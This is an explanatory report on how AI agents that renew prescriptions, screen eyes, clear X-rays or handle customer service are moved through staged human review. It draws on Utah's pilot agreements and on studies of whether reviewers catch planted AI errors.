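Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, has a narrower agreement with Utah. Its agent renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as anxiety and depression, but may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must be stable and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Cases with signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects go straight to a clinician.

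Legion's phases resemble Doctronic's, with the important addition of minimum rates of physician agreement with the agent. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, the rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000, so Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

Doctronic's contract lists measures but sets no pass mark for any of them. Phase one covers the share of eligible requests that the agent approves, the concordance rate, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The office writes in its FAQ that missing a benchmark stops an agent from advancing, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Doctronic has missed one. The contract also doesn't specify whether a rise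 or a fall in each measure is good. Pharmacists might ask for a physician less often because the agent has improved, or because they have stopped checking its prescriptions.

Pass marks based on a simple agreement rate treat all disagreements alike, whether a physician prefers a 30-day supply to a 90-day one or spots a dangerous interaction. Doctronic's terms handle this better, since they require it to analyse each disagreement and grade the risk with a published scoring method. Sensible terms would limit the total number of disagreements and set a much lower limit on serious ones.

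### The pilots announced in October 2026

On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots: Nolla Health's for first acne prescriptions, August AI's for prescription refills, and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

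Nolla's agent has a harder job than Doctronic's because it must diagnose the patient before it prescribes. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. To compensate, the state limits the agent to mild drugs. It may prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, but no pills. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

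Physician review is also heavier at the start. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The agent then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

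Using two physicians also lets the state find out how often they disagree with each other. If two doctors choose different creams in 8% of cases, an agent that disagrees with one of them in 5% may be doing very well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to include this comparison in quarterly public reports. The reports should also give the date of each change of phase and the results that triggered it.

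The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months when the service becomes available to customers. Doctronic's 12 months started when its agreement was signed, so part of that time passed before it had any patients.

Utah is also bringing in outside reviewers, which partly answers the complaint that it was relying on companies to assess themselves. Evaluators approved by the AI office will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, alongside the clinicians and medical board members who already comment on them. For Nolla and Expect Fitness, independent auditors and academic health organisations will check de-identified decision logs and try to break the safeguards. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office has signed contracts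 with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back.

Some of this may become permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises draft language that the office published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft separates assistive systems, which take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, from directive ones, which act under an approved written protocol before a provider's review. A third class diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if a provider reviews the particular output for the particular patient before the output reaches the patient. Reading every renewal afterwards, as in Doctronic's phase two, would not meet that definition. The office describes the draft as "not set in stone".

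### The same sequence in customer service

A shop that wants an agent to handle complaints about broken kettles can follow a similar order. It begins with a silent trial, in which the agent works out a reply and a refund for each real message without showing them to the support team. Afterwards, a manager compares them with what the staff did. Next, the agent drafts replies for staff to edit and send. Then it sends some replies itself, perhaps to 5% of customers or only about deliveries. Last, the shop gives it access to the refund tool, with a low limit.

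The silent trial deserves more attention than it gets because it gives a cleaner comparison between the agent's decisions and those of staff. Once staff can see a draft, they agree with it partly because they have seen it. In a silent trial, they decide without knowing what the agent would do. Utah's physicians, by contrast, judge renewals that the agent has already proposed.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the drafting stage among 5,172 support workers at a software company. An AI tool suggested replies during live chats, and workers could use, edit or ignore them. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced workers got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. As at Penda, the recommendations helped without the software acting alone.

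Airbnb has described the later steps. In 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told investors that about half of the company's American users had an AI support agent that answered them directly, and that the rest would soon get it. He said the agent had reduced the share of people who needed a human by 15%. The next step was to let it act, for example by cancelling a reservation instead of explaining how to cancel one. The 15% is Airbnb's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the people who never reached a human had their problems solved.

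Customer service can pass through these stages much faster than medicine. A shop with 2,000 requests a day collects 250 labelled cases in about three hours, but they all come from one morning, so they won't include requests from the week after Christmas or about a faulty batch of kettles. A stage therefore needs a minimum length as well as a minimum number of cases. Nolla's agreement has both, with at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second.

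### What would send an agent back a stage

An obvious objection to staging is that it creates pressure to reach the last stage. While Doctronic is in phase one, it has to pay a physician to read each $4 renewal. The state also has a reason to move past phase one. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, so a pilot that never left phase one would give Utah little evidence of benefit. The 12-month limit adds to the pressure. By the end of the eleventh month, the company submits a report in which it can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

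The whole programme has also moved quickly. Utah announced first prescriptions by AI nearly three weeks before Doctronic's original term ended, which is the kind of growth Mello warned about. But the newer agreement is stricter, so the state seems to be learning.

An agreement can resist this pressure if it specifies what would send the agent back. Three of Utah's four prescribing agreements show how much the terms can differ:

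| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Final stage | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month, plus escalations and side effects |
| To advance | State approval; no pass mark in the contract | Above 98% agreement, then above 99% | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |
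| To go back | No set trigger | None in the state's summary | A critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event |

Utah can end Doctronic's contract at any time and for any reason. It can also impose extra safeguards, which presumably could include a return to prior review, but no particular result requires it to. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement ends, and the contract specifies no intermediate step.

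Nolla must report any of the events in the table within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription its agent handles. This works well for a sudden failure but may miss a gradual one. Suppose the agent's agreement with physicians slips from 97% to 90% over six months in the final stage, and nobody is seriously hurt. The office's general rule stops an agent from advancing when it misses a benchmark, but this agent would already be in the last stage.

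The agent can also change after it passes. Doctronic's proposal includes regularly updating the system's clinical guidelines and training the AI on patients' results. The agent in phase three could therefore differ from the one physicians checked in phase one, and the contract doesn't require the new version to repeat the earlier phases. A shop has the same problem whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model.

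The state could fix most of this by naming the triggers in advance. A group of medications might return to prior review after a serious injury, a change of model, or two wrongly approved renewals in one month's sample. A refund agent could return to prior approval within minutes if the company adopts Reavis's automatic switch. Any fixed threshold will sometimes return a sound agent to prior review after an unlucky month, which would take up a few weeks of doctors' time. Doctronic would also have to keep enough physicians available to resume prior review, and pay them while the agent was doing well.

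## The case for letting agents act alone on bounded tasks now

Some researchers and companies think an agent can already act alone on a bounded task, meaning one with a fixed question, few permitted answers and clear rules about which cases go to a person. They think keeping doctors on standby for such tasks is a poor use of the doctors' time. They want thorough testing before launch, but no approval of each action afterwards. They argue that reviewers are scarce and slow, that a reviewer can change a correct answer to a wrong one, and that critics hold agents to a standard of care that many patients never get.

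### Dividing the cases

The argument gained support after a surprising result in 2024. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written diagnostic cases and let half of them use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, concluded from findings like this that doctors and AI should often work separately. "Simply giving physicians A.I. tools and expecting automatic improvements doesn't work," they wrote in a *New York Times* essay quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). In July 2025 they proposed an alternative in *Radiology*, which the journal's publisher, RSNA, summarises in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). AI might prepare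 the patient's history before a radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist might read the scan first and leave the report to AI. A hospital might also divide the cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and the two sharing the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol prefer dividing cases between software and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. In one of their examples, software clears normal screening scans and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. This saves far more time than having software draft reports. If software clears 30 of a radiologist's 100 scans but she still has to look at all 30, she saves little more than the time spent typing.

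Rajpurkar says the evidence favours neither full automation nor having AI assist with every case. He and Topol want pilots in working hospitals, published results and a new body to certify these systems for clinical use. Rajpurkar also says "we're not there yet" on software that could match a senior trainee across a whole range of tasks.

### How a reviewer can make a good answer worse

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went further. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports. They rely largely on pooled experiments with human reviewers, which the next section examines.

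The logic is easy to check with the agent's error rate *p* and the reviewer's detection rate *d* from the earlier sum. Let *f* be the fraction of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove when

(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *d*

If an agent errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of those errors still introduces more errors than they fix if they wrongly change more than about one in 165 correct answers. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, that limit falls to about one in 1,665. A doctor who reviews in the same way throughout can therefore reduce errors when the agent is mediocre but add them once it is excellent.

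But this sum counts all mistakes equally. A doctor who needlessly delays ten prescription renewals by a day and stops one dangerous drug combination has made nine more mistakes than she prevented, but most patients would still want her to review their renewals.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, so their essay supports preparing for autonomous agents more than deploying them now. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that a few recent studies found that doctors matched or beat AI. Two of the co-authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

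One of their examples does involve real patients and a bounded task. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes either adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI or had the usual care, in which a clinician adjusts the dose. The AI group reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the usual-care group. The trial had only 32 participants, but adjusting insulin suits this approach unusually well because the patient's next blood sugar readings show whether the last change was right. The slow part of ordinary care is waiting for someone to look at those readings.

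### What waiting costs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses a 2014 review to quantify the harm of delay in its May 2026 memorandum. The review links failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable healthcare spending.

Both figures are estimates for all patients who miss their medication, including those who forget it, stop because of side effects or can't afford it. A renewal agent can help only the patients who would have carried on if renewing had been easier. The deaths are also associated with skipping tablets, not shown to be caused by it, and people who skip them may be at greater risk for other reasons.

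Doctronic has tried to narrow the figure down. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the cost to people being unable to renew a prescription. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he attributes the 30% to "friction in the system", and one of his examples is a patient who can't afford the medicine, but Doctronic's agent doesn't make drugs cheaper. Taken at face value, his estimate would account for 37,500 of the 125,000 deaths a year. The share that faster renewals would prevent is unknown, but Pavelle's second description suggests it is well below 30%.

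The office's estimates of adults without a regular doctor should also be read with care. Besides the 22.1% for Utah given earlier, it cites national figures of 9.7% from a federal survey and about 25% from KFF, a health-policy organisation. Part of the gap between the national figures probably comes from the questions. The federal question was about a usual place to go for care, while KFF asked about a primary care doctor, so someone who always goes to the same walk-in clinic could be counted in KFF's figure but not in the federal one. None of the three figures measures how many people can't get a renewal, because some of these adults use telehealth and others have no prescription to renew.

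The office also notes that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the agent could handle a renewal in minutes. That is a strong argument for using the agent but a weaker one for removing the reviewer, because a doctor who checks the draft within an hour still spares the patient most of the wait. Review becomes a bottleneck only when there are more requests than the available doctors can read.

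With the invented figures used earlier, reviewing a renewal costs $15 and prevents $120 of harm, for a net benefit of $105. If the queue grows so long that one patient in 50 gives up and stops taking the drug, review does more harm than good when the average lapse costs more than $5,250. A short gap in lisinopril usually costs far less than that, and a stroke costs far more, so whether review is worthwhile depends on how long the lapses last.

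Supporters also object to comparing the agent with an ideal doctor. Utah's office considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a video appointment. It recommended encouraging these steps rather than requiring them, partly because telehealth services have for years renewed prescriptions without seeing earlier records. A requirement would hold the agent to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet. But the office admits that those records matter most for patients with long-term illnesses.

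N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, told Managed Healthcare Executive that renewing prescriptions isn't "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". He welcomes anything that keeps people on their medicines when they can't get an appointment. He is less enthusiastic about patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, getting the agent while wealthier patients keep their doctors. Judging the agent against poor access also gives people little reason to improve that access.

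### Microsoft's simulated patients

Comparing an agent with ordinary care requires knowing how well ordinary doctors do. Microsoft tried to measure this in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and individual physicians worked through the same simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share that each diagnosed correctly:

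| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation. The doctor or system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only what the doctor or system asks for. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the treatment would stay largely the same.

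MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed it with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

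In the 2025 version, the physicians scored 20%, but the researchers had barred them from looking anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* to this restriction and to drawing broad conclusions from 21 generalists. The *Science* study addressed the first objection by allowing references, which cut the gap on the hard cases from 61 percentage points to a still very large 47.

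The simulation leaves out much of what makes the lisinopril renewal risky. The gatekeeper has the complete file and answers accurately, whereas the man with high blood pressure forgets to mention his spironolactone. The doctors type their questions into a chat window and can't see or examine anyone. In practice they would refer many of the hard cases to specialists, who took no part in the comparison. As Nori and colleagues point out, the hard set also contains no healthy people, so it can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Each case ends at the diagnosis, before any treatment.

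Even if the system scored as well in a hospital, that wouldn't justify letting it act alone, because it got one in five typical emergency cases wrong. That may be much better than a lone physician would do under the same conditions, but an agent that started treatment on its own would treat those patients for the wrong illness. Diagnosis from scratch is also one of the least bounded tasks in medicine. Microsoft's result is good evidence that a doctor's judgment is no longer automatically better than the system's, but it doesn't show much about prescription renewals.

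Evidence from real patients is starting to appear. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported in April 2026 that an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently, but it hasn't announced a start date.

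### Eye screening without a doctor

The best precedent for letting AI act alone is IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, before today's language models existed. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, and it never went through a stage of making recommendations for a doctor to approve.

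A trial replaced that stage. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.) Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers also took wider images and a second kind of scan, which expert graders in Wisconsin used to decide who had the disease. The company had to freeze the software before the trial, and it had discussed the pass marks with the FDA.

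| | Result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the system detected | 87.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the system cleared | 90.7% | 82.5% |

The system missed 25 of the 198 people who had more than a mild form of the disease, though it caught all of the most severe cases. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could be as low as 82%.

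This design resembles the silent trial described for the kettle shop, but improves on it greatly by measuring how often the software was right. The Wisconsin graders could judge this because they had better images than the software did. A concordance rate measures only agreement with a doctor, who may be wrong. The independent check was needed because earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists examining eyes in the ordinary way detected only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard.

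The evidence for comparing the system with the care patients actually get is also much stronger here than for renewals. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as they should. Out of 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 238 would have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system would refer 208 of them, plus 71 people who didn't need a referral. A flawless specialist who saw half of the 1,000 would find 119.

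That advantage depends on patients having the test, and a randomised trial among young people with diabetes suggests that they will. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that every patient whose clinic offered the AI exam on the spot completed it. Among those told to see an eye doctor, 22% completed an exam, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. A referral still helps only the patients who go to the specialist.

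Other companies have followed. EyeArt, a similar system, got FDA clearance in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of another system, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the system. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

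Permission to work without a doctor was evidently not enough to bring autonomous eye screening into wide use. American insurers have had a billing code for it since 2021, but fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had an AI screening between 2019 and 2023, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

Autonomy also has drawbacks after launch. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that without a clinician, the makers lose continuing feedback they could learn from. Software that answers one question also ignores everything else. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. An eye doctor doing a full examination might have noticed the other six. Utah's doctors attribute the same benefit to reviewing renewals.

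### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In Europe, software has begun doing the kind of work that Rajpurkar and Topol want to hand over. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes the report on a chest X-ray by itself if it is highly confident that the image is normal and sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues tested the software in 2023 on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had caught 72%. It could have cleared 120 of the 429 normal images (28%), but those made up only 7.8% of all the images. A hospital that adopted it would spare its radiologists from reading about one X-ray in 13.

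Despite the 99.1% figure, the software would have cleared ten abnormal images along with the 120 normal ones, so about one in 13 cleared patients had an abnormal X-ray, and one of them had a critical finding. The radiologists missed far more in total, including more critical findings. But a 2024 study from the same group, using different software, found that the AI's mistakes tended to be more serious than the radiologists', perhaps because radiologists also know why the patient came in. Both studies ran the software on old images. They give good estimates of what it would miss, but neither followed patients whose X-rays no radiologist had read.

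### Why these tasks were suitable

Eye screening could skip the recommendation stage because the software's task is so narrow. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), it gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives neither. Review of Optometry's *artificial intelligence takes on diabetic retinopathy* lists the patients who shouldn't use it, including anyone who is pregnant, has blurred vision or has had eye surgery.

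The consequences are also lopsided in a helpful way. A wrong referral costs a visit to a specialist, who will find no serious damage and treat nothing. A wrong all-clear is worse, but the disease usually develops slowly and the next screening is a year away. A renewal agent has fewer of these advantages:

| | Eye screening | Clearing chest X-rays | Renewing lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Photographs whose quality the software can check | An image without the patient's story | Records, plus what the patient remembers |
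| Answer key | Expert graders with better images | Radiologists' joint reading | None; good doctors may disagree |
| Who catches a wrong "yes, all fine" | Next year's screening | Perhaps nobody until symptoms get worse | The pharmacist, or a later blood test |
| Care without the agent | Often no examination | A radiologist, perhaps after a delay | A doctor's queue, telehealth or nothing |

The lack of a standard for judging prescription renewals matters most. Doctronic could run a large trial before launch, but it would first have to decide what counts as a correct renewal, and the only convincing evidence may be the patient's health months later.

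The two systems also differ in who takes responsibility, which a company could change right away. The manufacturer of the eye-screening system accepts liability by contract, while Doctronic's terms disclaimed it. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the manufacturer's approach innovative but exceptional.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In customer service, companies have deployed agents without waiting for trials. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI agent built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the agent was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It reported that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. It expected the agent to add $40 million to its profit that year.

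In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the agent and expanded its work, though many people had taken the news as the end of the experiment. By November 2025 the company was comparing the agent's work to that of 853 full-time staff and estimating savings of $60 million.

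The savings seem real, at least by Klarna's own account, and so does the loss of quality. The early figures were a poor guide to quality because they measured speed and repeat contact, and a customer who gives up after two minutes and never returns improves both figures. When Klarna changed course, it hired people to talk to customers whom the agent couldn't satisfy, and didn't ask them to approve the agent's actions. The change therefore isn't evidence for prior review, although people sometimes cite it that way.

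Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, misjudged demand when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that it hadn't properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

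The bank's figures should have raised doubts. 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 people is about 44 each, or nine a day, which would fill a job only if each call took most of an hour. The calls a bot removes are also likely to be the short ones, so the number of calls overstates the work it saves. The dispute was over how many people the bank needed once the bot was running. The bank could have misjudged that number even with a perfectly accurate bot, so the mistake doesn't show that the bot gave wrong answers.

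Both companies treated the agent's new role and the smaller workforce as a single decision. A shop that lets its agent refund broken kettles without human review could instead keep its support staff through at least one busy season. It could then see how many customers still want to talk to a person before deciding how many people to employ.

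## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

In the most comparable experiments, reviewers did much worse than the earlier calculations assumed. Those calculations used a made-up figure of 60% for the share of an agent's errors that a reviewer catches.

The share of an agent's mistakes that reviewers catch is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows which outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many the reviewers miss.

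### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted theirs in messages to patients. They recruited 20 practising primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington and gave them 18 AI-drafted replies to the kind of question that patients send through a clinic's website. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

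- a typing error in the name of a drug
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, so the doctors did no better on a potentially fatal mistake. One doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one uncorrected.

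Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A clinic that counts edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly concluded that those doctors had reviewed the draft carefully.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

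This was a small test with invented patients, and a doctor who knows the child might read more carefully. But the test was easier than real work in one way, because more than one draft in five contained a significant error, and a doctor who spotted one had good reason to check the rest more closely. With a better system, a doctor might read a hundred sound drafts before reaching a bad one.

### What doctors do with drafts at work

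Hospitals have used such drafts since 2023. Studies of everyday use are much larger than Biro's, but they mostly measured how often staff used the drafts and how long they took.

A team at New York University followed more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months. When the software offered a draft reply, staff started from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but only a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording.

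Other hospitals report similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of use from 12% to 36% at several sites. At one of them, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low and that almost all drafts needed editing before being sent.

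The low rates of use make these doctors look far more careful than the doctors in Biro's study. But a doctor who ignores a draft is writing a reply instead of reviewing one, so these rates don't show what happens when a doctor accepts a well-written draft that is wrong. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of safe use, although they didn't count errors in the drafts or the replies.

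The amount of editing doesn't show how many mistakes clinicians catch. In one Dutch example, a patient who had recently had norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician advised four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high. That change may have been a correction or just the doctor's habit, and counting matching words can't distinguish the two. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much bigger comparison of AI drafts with doctors' real replies, based on 146,000 conversations at a rural health system. It has the same limitation, because a doctor's reply can differ from the draft without correcting a mistake.

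Drafts sometimes contain dangerous mistakes. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues summarise, doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts to invented cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models probably do better, but even a tenth of that rate would be noticeable at a hospital that sends thousands of messages a week.

Drafts also saved clinicians little time. Dutch clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, against 157 for those who wrote from scratch. They typed for less time but read for longer. At NYU the saving was 24 seconds out of nearly six minutes. If careful reading uses up most of the time a draft saves, a clinic that bought the software to save time has a reason to want its clinicians to read less carefully.

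### When the advice is wrong

Biro's test allowed for both forms of automation bias that the FDA describes. Doctors could follow wrong advice (the misspelt drug name) or fail to act because nothing prompted them (the missing warning about a blood clot). But the test couldn't show how the same doctors would have replied without a draft, and some of them might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

A randomised trial better isolates the effect of the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes one with 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant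 errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and that the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, even when looking at the advice was optional. But the trial doesn't show how often doctors caught mistakes. The comparison group received correct suggestions, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would be needed to separate the two effects.

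Cooley's lawyers criticised the FDA for basing its concern about automation bias on a single aeronautics paper, but experiments with doctors now give that concern some support. The FDA also claims that urgency makes the bias worse. This trial did not test that claim, because it varied the advice but not the time available.

### Approving a whole consultation

Google has tested human review of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that must not give the patient any individual advice until a doctor approves it.

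AMIE takes the history, and a second agent checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. When the interview ends, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary-care doctor then sees the full transcript beside the note on a screen. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

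Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing doctors didn't know who or what had done each interview.

The reviewing doctors accepted AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios, sometimes after editing it. They accepted the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages equally often, and the early-career doctors' messages in 48 scenarios. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

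The doctors reviewed AMIE's work critically despite the high acceptance rate. Across all the groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. They added tests, advised more urgent care and cut AMIE's long explanations. According to the researchers' own reading of the cases, the doctors also consistently corrected details that AMIE had got wrong. Some of those details mattered. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

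Yet when independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing, they found that the reviewers had improved only four of AMIE's 60 cases and made 13 worse. The reviewers improved ten of the drafts by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 12 of those by early-career doctors. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis had been right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% and 53% for the human groups, so reviewers had fewer errors to correct in its drafts and more chances to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The earlier formula for wrongly changed answers predicts this pattern.

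The 13 cases may overstate the damage. Reviewers often removed AMIE's reasons for its diagnosis to shorten the note, and the independent doctors may have preferred notes that included them. The effect on treatment plans was smaller. Adding "go to hospital if the pain gets worse" may also help the patient more than improving the order of a list of diagnoses. Several reviewers said they had wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software didn't allow.

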